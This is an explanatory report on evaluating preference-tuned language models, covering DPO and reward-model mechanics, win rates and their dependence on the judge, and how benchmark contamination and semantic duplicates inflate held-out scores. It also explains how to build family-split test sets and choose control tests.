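# Evaluating preference-tuned language models on held-out prompts with rubric scores and independent correctness checks

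## What preference tuning changes and what an evaluation has to show

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model can already write fluent text and follow simple instructions, and developers train it further to produce responses that a person or another model prefers, or that better meet a written list of criteria. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). An evaluation has to show whether the model after this stage (the tuned model) is better than the model before it (the starting model), and at what.

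Preference tuning adjusts a model to raise a score, so a score of the same kind will nearly always be higher after tuning than before. How much the increase means depends on where the score came from, so an account of evaluation has to start with the training.

### What a preference pair records

Most preference tuning starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. *Tutorial 403*, part of Thinking Machines Lab's documentation for its model-training service Tinker, gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of gravity. One response calls gravity "the force that attracts objects with mass toward each other", and the other says gravity "is like magnets but for everything". The first is labeled better. Few readers would object, but the label doesn't include a reason. The first response is more accurate, but it is also longer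 (twelve words against seven) and sounds more like a textbook. A model trained on thousands of such pairs can learn any or all of these traits.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers collect preference labels. Raters see two responses side by side and mark their preference on a scale, such as five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie. Developers commonly reduce this rating to A or B before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

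Lambert also points out that the chosen response is often better only in comparison with the rejected one, and both may be wrong. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24, which is 408. One response sets out its working neatly and arrives at 398, while the other gives only 48. A sensible rater picks 398. The label accurately records the rater's preference, but training on it pushes the model slightly towards a wrong answer with neat working. Raters also have biases that aren't in their instructions. Lambert lists preferences for longer answers, certain formatting and flattery, and warns that these pass easily into the final model.

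Preference data can also reflect correctness, because where a program can check answers, developers can build pairs in which the chosen response is right and the rejected one wrong. Lambert's clearest example is mathematics, and another is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must begin with the letter g. He argues that style is central to RLHF's value and that the method improves capability as well as the user's experience, in reply to critics who used to dismiss it as "just style transfer". He may well be right in general, but that does not show that tuning made any particular model more capable. Checking is also awkward in practice, because developers use preferences where right answers are hardest to verify. Thinking Machines Lab describes pairwise feedback as a natural fit for tasks without a simple correctness criterion that a program can compute.

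### From pairs to a tuned model

Raters cannot read every response that a model writes during training. In RLHF, developers therefore train a preference model, a second model that predicts which of two responses a rater would choose. The classic version gives each response a single number, r, and turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

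P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal reward scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, lists what goes into that score: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

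During reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

A judge is any person or model that scores a response or picks the better of two. The training judge is the judge whose scores or choices provided the training signal, or the preference model used in its place.

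DPO reaches a similar end without a separate preference model. Its loss, the quantity that training drives down, is for each pair:

L = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) ) ] )

Here p(chosen) is the probability of the chosen response given the prompt under the model being trained, and p₀(chosen) is its probability under a fixed reference model, normally the starting model. The first logarithm therefore measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as the first logarithm increases relative to the second.

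The formula comes from the RLHF objective, which is to maximize the average r minus β times the divergence from the starting model. The best model under that objective gives each response the probability p₀ × e^(r/β), divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for r gives β log(p/p₀) plus a term that is the same for both responses. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two values of r, so this term cancels, leaving β times the bracket above inside σ. The tuned model can therefore also serve as its own preference model.

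In the first pair of the same Thinking Machines tutorial's worked example, training raises the log-probability of the chosen response from −2.5 to −2.0 and lowers that of the rejected response from −2.5 to −3.0. The bracketed term in the loss is then 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. With β at its default of 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.1), or about 0.644. Before training, the two models were identical, so the bracketed term was zero and the loss was 0.693.

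A higher β keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model. For the chosen response to reach a 90% probability, the bracket has to grow to about 22 when β is 0.1 but only to about 4.4 when β is 0.5, so training's push to move the model further weakens much sooner at the higher setting.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If both responses had become less likely, with log-ratios of −0.5 and −1.5 (invented numbers), the loss would still be 0.644. The loss is also computed on recorded responses, whereas users see new ones that the tuned model writes. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in a theoretical paper, *Preference learning made easy*, that a lower DPO loss need not bring a higher win rate in actual comparisons. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of improvement, even on the preference that the developer trained for.

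Rubric-based training takes its reward from a list of weighted criteria. A judge, usually a language model, marks each response against the criteria, and the weighted marks become the reward for reinforcement learning. For the gravity prompt, the criteria might be that the response mentions mass, keeps to one sentence and avoids jargon. The judge can score a response without comparing it to another, and people can inspect the reasons for the score. The marks are still the judge's opinion, though, so a criterion such as "the answer is correct" is only as reliable as the judge's ability to tell whether it is.

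### Win rate and the comparison policy

The usual summary of a preference evaluation is the win rate. The tuned model answers a set of prompts, an opponent supplies a response to each of them, and a judge picks the better of the two. The opponent may be the starting model, another company's model or a file of recorded answers. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, has the formula in its evaluation guide:

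win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / completed comparisons

If a model has a hypothetical 120 wins, 20 ties and 60 losses, and each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 130/200, or 65%. A win rate of 50% means the model and its opponent did equally well.

The prompts should be held out, meaning that developers kept them out of training. A model may do well on training prompts because it has already received rewards for those answers.

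The win rate has a good theoretical case behind it. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a form of it is the only evaluation of a generative model that accounts for both the preferences in the comparison data and how often each kind of item occurs there. Their definition leaves the evaluator to choose the prompts, the judge and the opponent. Changing any of these changes the quantity being measured, so "a win rate of 70%" is close to meaningless without them. The proof is also about preference data, so if the raters preferred confident errors, the win rate would reflect that preference too.

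The order of the responses also matters, because some judges favour whichever comes first. TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, has an evaluation tool that shuffles the order for each comparison by default (*TRL documentation*).

This report uses "comparison policy" to mean the judge, rubric, opponent and order of presentation, which together determine how two responses become a win or a loss. The term is not standard. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the model that acts, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Completers*, a page on how its software represents models, uses the word in that sense. Some readers will therefore take "comparison policy" to mean only the opponent. The definition here includes the opponent, so changing the opponent changes the comparison policy, as does changing the judge, the rubric or the order.

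### A pipeline whose training judge also marks the test

Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 407* runs through the whole RLHF process in about an hour and a half of computing time and includes enough detail to show what a win rate can and cannot establish.

Training begins with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a nine-billion-parameter model that has not been trained to follow instructions. Stage one fine-tunes it on No Robots, a collection of instructions and answers that people wrote, to produce the starting model. Stage two trains another copy of the base model as the preference model, using pairs of responses from Anthropic's HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) collection. This model learns to read a prompt with both responses and predict which one the human rater preferred. It answers with one token (A, B or Tie), and output that the software cannot recognise scores the same as a tie, according to Thinking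 Machines Lab's reference page *tinker_cookbook.preference.PreferenceModelFromChatRenderer*.

Stage three is reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes four responses, and the preference model compares every pair in both orders, giving twelve verdicts. Each response's reward depends on the share of its comparisons that it wins. Because the responses are compared only with each other and a tie counts as half a win, the average share in each group of four is always one half, however good or bad the responses are. The average share of wins in training therefore can't be used to measure progress. To measure it, the tutorial includes a separate test that runs every ten steps on up to 256 held-out HHH comparisons.

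On this test the win rate starts at about 45% and climbs to about 70% in 40 steps (roughly 65% to 80% across runs). In a longer run it reaches about 93% by step 60 and levels off around 98% after about 200 steps. The code uses the same preference model to judge responses in training and in the test.

The tuned model's opponent is less clear. Each held-out comparison consists of a prompt and two recorded responses, so the opponent is probably one of these. Thinking Machines Lab does not state in the tutorial whether it is the response that raters chose, the one they rejected or some mixture, and the lab's index of classes for this part of the software, *tinker_cookbook.preference*, has no entry for the evaluator. The starting model's 45% win rate is only weak evidence that it was not facing itself, because a model facing itself should score about 50% and the standard error with 256 comparisons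 is about three percentage points. The opponent matters because a 98% win rate over rejected responses is a lesser feat than the same rate over chosen ones. Hugging Face, by contrast, states that its tool compares the trained model with a reference model, or with the initial model if the developer has supplied no reference.

Chance cannot explain a rise from 45% to 70%, let alone to 98%. If the held-out set is clean, memorization of particular training prompts cannot explain it either. The tuned model has learned to write responses that this preference model picks on prompts outside the training set, at least those from the same collection. This is a real result, and any working pipeline should produce it.

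The 98% win rate doesn't show how far anyone else would agree with the verdicts. In the tutorial, the preference model's test loss settles near 0.55. If that figure covers just the one-token verdict, it corresponds to a typical probability of about 58% for the response that the human chose, while assigning each response a 50% probability would give a loss of 0.69. The 58% is not an accuracy rate, and human labels are too noisy for any model to predict perfectly. Still, when a judge predicts human choices this weakly, a 98% win rate doesn't mean a 98% chance of pleasing a human. Tuning against such a judge can widen the gap between its verdicts and human preferences, as later evidence on training judges shows.

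The tutorial ends by asking a base model and a tuned model what the most important thing to consider is when learning a new programming language. The base model recommends syntax and semantics, then invents a follow-up question and starts to answer it. The tuned model recommends thinking about purpose and context, in two sentences, and stops soon after. Most people would find the tuned model's reply more pleasant, but the test does not measure correctness, since neither answer can be checked as right or wrong. The base model had also not been through stage one, so part of the difference may come from that stage's hand-written instructions rather than from preferences.

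The tutorial is meant to teach a pipeline, and its summary gives the goal of stage three as optimising the model against the preference model. The 98% win rate measures exactly that, so the tutorial is not at fault for using it. But citing the figure outside this setting as proof of a better model is misleading.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

A developer with a curve like this one may want to make any of the following claims about the tuned model, each of which can be true while the others are false.

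- The preference holds on new tasks. The evidence is a higher win rate or rubric score on prompts whose underlying task did not occur in training in any wording. Fresh prompts from the training collection may not be enough, because some of them can be old tasks in new words.
- The answers are more often right. This takes a correctness check, a test that does not depend on the judge's opinion, such as running a program against unit tests or comparing a result with a known answer. The starting model has to sit the same test, or there is no gain to speak of.
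- The gain survives a different comparison policy. Here the evaluator keeps the tuned model's responses as they are and changes the judge, the rubric, the opponent or the order of presentation. If the tuned model's lead over the starting model disappears when a different judge reads the same responses, the gain belonged to the original judge.

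## Why success on a reworded training prompt does not show transfer

An evaluator who wants to show that a preference holds on new tasks needs prompts that set new tasks. Rewording an old prompt is the easiest way to make it look new, but it leaves the task unchanged. Suppose the training data contained "What is 17 × 24?" and the test asks for "the product of 17 and 24". A model that has learned only that the answer for 17 and 24 is 408 will pass this test as easily as one that has learned to multiply.

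The same applies to judged preferences. If training rewarded one good sentence about gravity, the tuned model can repeat that sentence whenever someone asks for a short explanation of gravity, however they word the request, and the judge will keep preferring it. The evaluator can't infer from that win how the model would explain magnetism.

### How much a pass is worth

A test result favours one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The two explanations here are that the model has gained a general skill and that it has learned only the training item. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

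ratio = P(pass | general skill) / P(pass | learned only the item)

Suppose both kinds of model pass a paraphrase 95% of the time. The ratio is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so an evaluator who thought the two explanations equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards. Testing twenty more paraphrases would not help, because each result would also multiply the odds by 1.

If the test is instead a new task, such as 18 × 26, say the skilled model passes 80% of the time and the other model 30%. (The other model passes sometimes because the starting model could presumably already do some multiplication.) A pass is then 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7, times as likely from the skilled model, which moves even odds to a 73% probability of general skill. Three passes on separate new tasks would raise that probability to about 95%. Even the skilled model scores lower on new tasks (80%) than on paraphrases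 (95%), so a developer who switches from paraphrases to new tasks will see the headline score fall even though the evidence is better.

Paraphrases can still test a third explanation, that the model has tied its answer to the exact wording of the training prompt. If such a model passes a paraphrase only 20% of the time (also an invented figure), failing one is sixteen times as probable under this explanation as under either of the other two. A failure is therefore evidence that the model depends on the wording, while a pass makes that less likely.

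*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models (also called preference models in RLHF), uses paraphrases to test consistency. Each item has four responses in different styles and, for each style, a prompt that calls for it. Every prompt also has two paraphrases, making twelve prompts per item. A reward model that picks the formal response under one wording of a prompt and the chatty one under another has a fault that developers need to know about. Picking the same response under all three wordings shows only that the model is consistent across them.

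### Whether item learning survives rewording

The ratio of 1 rests on the assumption that a model can recognise a learned item when it is reworded. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, provided early evidence that it often can. They used a strong language model to rephrase questions from well-known tests, trained smaller models on the rephrased versions and then tested them on the originals. One arithmetic question is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats some, bakes with others and sells the rest. The rephrased version keeps the scenario and the numbers but replaces "lay" with "produce" and "breakfast" with "morning meal".

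After training, Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM-8K, the school arithmetic test that includes the ducks problem, and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks. On GSM-8K and MMLU, the untrained model's prompt included five worked examples and the trained model's included none, but that difference doesn't explain gains this large.

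Heavier rewording weakened the effect. When Yang and colleagues trained CodeLlama 13B on HumanEval solutions translated from Python into C, its score rose only to 48.2%. The ratio of 1 is therefore an idealisation that fits light paraphrases best. A model that has learned only the original item will sometimes fail a drastic rewrite, so a pass is some evidence of transfer.

Even so, rewording became a popular remedy for leaked test questions. In *CLEANEVAL*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues proposed paraphrasing leaked questions and translating them into another language and back. *Inference-Time Decontamination* similarly proposes detecting leaked questions and rewriting them at the same difficulty.

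Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, put both methods to a direct test, along with 18 others. They took ten models that showed no sign of having seen five benchmarks, trained each model on the original questions and tested it on the updated ones. They measured what they call contamination resistance:

resistance = 1 − (updated questions on which the result changed after contamination / all updated questions)

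Each result here is either right or wrong. If exposure to the original questions doesn't help a model answer the updated ones, its results on them don't change and resistance is 1.

None of the 20 methods had significantly higher resistance to contamination than the unchanged benchmark on all five benchmarks, though a method may have helped on some of them. This includes the four methods that generate questions with a different meaning from the originals. Because a heavy rewrite can make a question easier or harder, Sun and colleagues also checked whether an uncontaminated model got the same questions right before and after the update. No method did well on both measures.

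Their work also shows that a paraphrase test is easy to misread. Suppose a contaminated model scores 90% on the original questions and 80% on reworded ones, but would have scored 60% on the reworded ones before contamination (invented figures). It keeps a twenty-point advantage on the reworded questions, even though the ten-point drop could suggest that rewording removed the advantage. Detecting the remaining advantage requires the score from before contamination.

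### New items of a familiar kind

The test items discussed so far have been reworded training tasks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) also examined whether training on some items of a benchmark raises scores on its other items.

They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that shares the algorithmic core or logical structure of a test item, so that learning to solve the example is enough to solve the test item. This covers more than paraphrases. For example, one test item in their collection is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, so the same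 short program solves both.

One training question and one test question in GSM-8K differ only in their names and numbers. Both give a person's age now and a later birthday on which that person will be half as old as one relative and twice as old as another. Yang and colleagues did not settle whether this counted as contamination, but it almost certainly does under the newer definition.

Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3 Instruct, on duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items of both halves. The duplicates were either exact copies or synthetic semantic duplicates, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied worked reasoning for the answers. Each benchmark also had a related control test, on which a real gain in skill should show.

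- MuSR: murder mysteries in which the model must pick the killer from two suspects. The control was TrueDetective, another set of detective stories.
- ZebraLogic: grid puzzles in which a list of clues fixes who lives where and owns what. The control was ARC-Challenge, a test of school science.
- MBPP: short Python programming tasks. The control was HumanEval.

The results below are in per cent correct. Each benchmark has only one starting score, so that score appears in both columns.

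| Benchmark | Added training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | none | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | shuffled clues, new categories and paraphrase | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
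| MBPP | none | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, even though the model had not trained on any version of the unseen stories. Performance on TrueDetective did not change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, which means that performance improves on a benchmark's held-out items but not on related benchmarks.

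The likely reason is that MuSR's stories all come from the same generator. Each mystery is built from a logic tree with branches for means, motive and opportunity, so a model that learns to work through these branches can use the same method on every story in the set. The results with different teachers fit this explanation. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the worked reasoning, accuracy reached only about 82%, against 86–87% with Claude Opus 4.5 in runs of the same length. Topic alone wasn't enough, since training on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo's own data that most resembled MuSR items changed the score by at most three points.

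The problem extends beyond reworded prompts to new items from the same benchmark. The model improved on the unseen MuSR stories, which are strictly new tasks because training did not include them in any wording. But a model would do well on these stories whether it had learned a recipe for MuSR or become a better reasoner, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is again close to 1. The result shows improvement on MuSR-type items, and any wider claim needs tasks from other sources.

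The results on ZebraLogic were much weaker. Exact copies raised accuracy on both halves, with a larger gain on the seen half. Paraphrases raised accuracy on the seen half by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance, and the most heavily altered duplicates lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that stacked alterations made the training puzzles and their worked answers too different from the test. Olmo's reinforcement-learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set before the experiment began, so the model had already been trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

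The MBPP results go against the main pattern. Semantic duplicates raised accuracy about equally on the seen and unseen halves, and HumanEval accuracy also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly four points, so the rise is only a little over two standard errors of the difference, and chance may account for some of it. The rise may still be real transfer, because the duplicates were alternative solutions to the same tasks, with a comment above each line, and a model could well learn something general about programming from them. Exact copies produced a large gain on the seen half, hardly any on the unseen half, and a HumanEval score six points lower than before.

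An evaluator who looked only at the seen half of MBPP would have chosen the wrong model. The model trained on exact copies scored 63.0% there, and the model trained on semantic duplicates scored 55.1%. The semantic-duplicate model scored higher on the unseen half, but by a margin that could be due to chance. On HumanEval, it led by almost 18 points.

The flat scores on the other two controls are only weak evidence against transfer. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their controls are imperfect. Olmo's 28% on TrueDetective is barely above the roughly 24% expected from random guessing, and a test that is far too hard for a model may not show a moderate gain in reasoning. ARC-Challenge leaves plenty of room for improvement, but there is little reason to expect that getting better at logic puzzles would improve answers about science. HumanEval was the only control that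 both matched its benchmark and suited the model's level, and it was the only one on which the score changed. The gain on unseen MuSR items is well established, but it is unclear how much further it extends.

### Smaller doses

Training only on duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic proportion. From the MBPP duplicates in Olmo's training data, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then took 10,000 ordinary instruction examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR stories, four for each story.

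After ten passes through this data, all three models did better on the unseen MuSR stories than the same models trained on clean data. The lead was 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B. The Olmo result is the least secure because the two versions showed no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean model's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. Both Qwen models already had a significant lead after five passes.

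"Realistic" describes the rate of duplicates per test item. All 125 stories had duplicates at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the whole mixture. The rate comes from a programming benchmark with simple, common tasks, whereas Olmo's post-training data contains no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment shows that a small number of duplicates per item can raise scores on held-out items by about ten points, but a developer should not assume that every benchmark has duplicates in the training data.

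### Why ordinary filters miss duplicates

Developers try to remove test items from their training data, but most of their filters look for shared strings, such as 13 words or 50 characters in a row, and a semantic duplicate may not share any. Yang and colleagues found that a filter for ten-word overlaps caught none of their rephrased MMLU questions. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several model developers' published filters, along with some standard alternatives, on the natural duplicates they had found in Olmo's data. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 10.87% of the duplicates of CodeForces, a competitive programming set, and 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

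The kinds of duplicate explain the low figures. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted a sample of duplicates by type. In that sample, 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP duplicates shared only the algorithm with the test item and had a different problem statement. Ordinary paraphrases made up 10% and 19%, respectively.

The search that found these pairs was fallible. Spiesberger and colleagues picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each test item and asked a language model whether each was a duplicate. They report at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for about 76% of CodeForces problems. In a hand-checked sample, the model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem in each of five datasets, such errors alone could give nearly every problem an apparent duplicate. A second check by a stronger model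 should have removed many of these errors, and a 5.5% error rate cannot explain why 40% of the closest MBPP matches counted as duplicates. Duplicates are therefore clearly common, but it is less certain that every MBPP problem has one. Spiesberger and colleagues think their figures are too low, if anything, because the search also missed real duplicates and covered only 1% of the pretraining data.

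Duplicates of both benchmarks also turned up in Olmo's DPO data, which contains about 260,000 preference pairs. These matter more than pretraining duplicates when evaluating preference tuning. The starting and tuned models share the same pretraining, so a duplicate there raises both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. A duplicate in the preference pairs can help only the tuned model, and the higher score looks like a gain from tuning. String filters will not prevent this, so the evaluator has to keep whole families of prompts out of training, as described in the next section.

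### Evidence from preference-tuned models

Nearly all the experiments above used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a given answer. Spiesberger and colleagues started their main experiments from Olmo 3 Instruct, which had already been through DPO and reinforcement learning, but the training they added was supervised. The size of the effect may well differ when a model is trained on preferences.

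DPO may behave more like supervised training than reinforcement learning does, because a preference pair can contain the full solution to a test item, whereas reinforcement learning only scores the model's own attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that including test questions in the supervised stage raised one model's scores by 8.8 points on average, while including them in a short reinforcement-learning run made no significant difference. A technical overview, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), adds that DPO may generalize poorly when the preference data covers few cases, and that training on the model's own responses, as RLHF does, can reduce this problem.

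Olmo's development provides more direct, though uncontrolled, evidence about preference tuning. Its ZebraLogic score was 18% after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after DPO and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the DPO data. They attribute the first rise to a general improvement in logical reasoning and the second to the exact copies in the reinforcement-learning data. If they are right, the larger gain came from preference tuning and was genuine, so not every improvement should be dismissed as contamination. But no control test supports either explanation. The DPO stage might instead have taught the model to finish its answers or to put them in the format the scoring program requires.

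None of this work trains a model on preference pairs made from semantic duplicates and then tests it on unseen items with a suitable control. The argument about paraphrases doesn't depend on such an experiment, because it concerns what a test can distinguish, whatever the training method. However, the likely size of the false gain after DPO or RLHF is unknown.

### Whether transfer matters if training covers everything

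Some researchers would reply that transfer is the wrong thing to worry about. Most people ask language models for fairly common things, and a developer can put examples of all of them into the training data. If a model reverses lists, drafts complaint letters and explains gravity well, its users have no reason to care whether it learned a general skill or very many recipes. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own project and call it valid. They answer that developers who take this route should say so, because people usually interpret test scores on the assumption that training and test data are separate. They also doubt that filling in between known examples, even very well, is equivalent in practice to handling unfamiliar problems.

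The objection is sound when the claim is modest. A company that tunes a model to answer questions about its refund policy needs good answers to those questions, so it makes sense to test the model on reworded versions of them. If the model does well, the company can claim that it handles the training questions however customers word them, but not that it would handle a new policy.

The claim that a general-purpose model's training covers all common tasks needs evidence, and a public benchmark is a poor source of it. Benchmark items circulate widely and get copied, but users' unusual requests do not, so training data will tend to cover a benchmark better than it covers real use. To test the claim, an evaluator would have to sample tasks from actual use, including rare ones, and check how well the model does on those with no counterpart in the training data.

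## Building a held-out set that can show transfer

Setting aside a random fifth of the prompts, the simplest way to make a held-out set, fails when the collection contains several wordings of each task. With five wordings per task, the chance that a test prompt's other four wordings all fall in the test set too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so nearly every test prompt would have a reworded copy in training.

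### Splitting by family

The evaluator avoids this by grouping the prompts into families, then splitting the families, and only then writing paraphrases. A prompt family contains all the prompts that share one underlying task and answer, whatever their wording. "What is 17 × 24?" and "the product of 17 and 24" belong to one family, and "What is 18 × 26?" belongs to another. Each family also needs labels for its type (here, two-digit multiplication) and its domain (arithmetic).

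The evaluator then randomly assigns whole families to the training set or the test set. To test for wider transfer, they also reserve some entire family types and at least one entire domain for the test set. They add paraphrases only after this split, and keep each one in the same set as its family.

Grouping takes judgement when a task has no single right answer. For example, a complaint about a late parcel and a complaint about a broken one might or might not be the same task. A workable rule is to group them if learning to answer one would be enough to answer the other well. In doubtful cases it is safer to merge the families, because separating them needlessly can put a duplicate of a test item into training, whereas merging only reduces the sample size a little.

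Test families also have to stay away from everything else that shaped the tuned model:

- The preference pairs, including any that the developer took from public collections.
- The preference model's training data. The tuned model never trains on these prompts directly, but a preference model that has learned what wins on a test family can reward the same content elsewhere.
- Rubric writing. People who read the test prompts while drafting a training rubric will tend to write criteria that fit those prompts.
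- The choice of checkpoint, meaning which saved copy of the model to keep.

### Searching for leftovers

Labels separate only the prompts the evaluator has labelled. Data from elsewhere can still contain duplicates, so the next step is to search the training data for them. The search that Spiesberger and colleagues ran on Olmo's data also works here.

First, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. For each test item, the evaluator then retrieves the closest training items. Looking well beyond the first match finds more duplicates. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, while about 76% had one among the closest 100 in each dataset. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8 (the maximum is 1), only 60–85% were duplicates, so closeness alone isn't enough to identify them.

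A judge model therefore classifies each candidate pair by whether solving the training item is enough to solve the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It caught at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs. It did worse when one task was only part of the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP.

The last step is to read the flagged pairs by hand, because real duplicates may be rare enough for false alarms to outnumber them. If f is the share of harmless pairs that the judge flags by mistake and m is the share of duplicates that it misses, then

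true share of duplicates = (flagged share − f) / (1 − m − f)

As an invented example, suppose the judge flags 60 of 1,000 pairs, with f at 5% and m at 20%. The true share of duplicates is 0.01/0.75, or about 1.3%, so only about 11 of the 60 flagged pairs are duplicates, and the judge has missed two or three more. A person can read the 60 flagged pairs and a random sample of the unflagged ones in an afternoon.

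The evaluation report should give the number of pairs searched, flagged and confirmed, and what happened to the confirmed pairs. Before training, the developer can delete the training items in those pairs. After training, the evaluator can move the affected families to the paraphrase group, where they are still useful.

### A ladder of distance

The evaluator can order the prompts by how much they differ from the training prompts. In the example below, training rewarded one-sentence explanations of science. Each gain is the tuned model's rubric score minus the starting model's score on the same prompts, in points out of 100. The figures are invented.

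| Distance from training | Example | Gain | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | Explain gravity in one sentence. | +18 | 100% |
| Paraphrases | In a single sentence, what is gravity? | +17 | 94% |
| New items of a known family type | Explain magnetism in one sentence. | +9 | 50% |
| New task types in the same domain | Find the mistake in a pupil's account of free fall. | +2 | 11% |
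| A new domain | Draft a complaint about a late parcel. | not yet run | – |

The 94% on paraphrases shows that the gain doesn't depend on exact wording. The drop from 17 points to 9 is more informative because it suggests that about half of the gain came from training on these particular tasks. The remaining nine points support a claim about one-sentence explanations of science, but not about explaining science in general, because the gain on new task types is two points and may well be chance. Averaging the four groups into a single gain of 11.5 points would hide these differences.

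The ladder compares gains because absolute scores are misleading. Both models may score lower on new items because the items are harder than the training prompts or their rubric is stricter. The percentage of the gain retained is also unreliable when the gain on training prompts is small. If that gain is only two points, "50% retained" means one point, which is too small to support a claim.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a ladder of this kind for mathematics in *OMEGA*, using 40 problem generators that also compute the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. They rewarded correct answers, so the results show how a ladder works but not what preference tuning does. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained level of difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles, so the model kept 87% of its gain. In geometry, the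 gains were 31 and 8 points, so it kept 26%. When a problem combined two skills the model had practised separately, the gain was in most cases about six points or less.

Sun, Hu and colleagues also wrote problems that look familiar but on which the practised method fails or becomes impractically slow. Gains on these problems were close to zero. In one set, on the rank of matrices, accuracy rose by 56 points on the familiar problems but fell from 70% to 40% on those that needed a new approach. An evaluator who measured distance by subject would have judged the two kinds of problem to be close, since both are about matrices. Family types should therefore reflect the method of solution as well as the topic.

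Held-out prompts can differ from training prompts in wording or in difficulty, and a model can handle one kind of difference well and the other poorly. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that varying the instructions used in supervised fine-tuning helped models follow unseen instructions, while training on worked reasoning helped them with harder tasks such as larger puzzle grids.

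### Choosing a control test

A control test should come from a different source than the training data and the main test, so that a recipe that fits them doesn't also fit the control test. The starting model also has to score well above chance and well below the maximum on the control test.

A simple calculation shows why a score near chance is a problem. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability g of guessing right:

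score = k + (1 − k) × g

On TrueDetective, the detective test from the MuSR experiment, guessing gives about 24% and the starting model scored 28.3%, so k, the share of answers it knew, was only about 6%. Increasing k by half would have raised the score by about two points, which is less than its standard error of 3.3 points. On a four-option test where the model knows half of the answers, it scores 62.5%, and increasing k by half would add almost 19 points. The comparison is crude, because raising k from 50% to 75% is much harder than raising it from 6% to 9%, but it shows why an unchanged score near chance is weak evidence that training didn't help.

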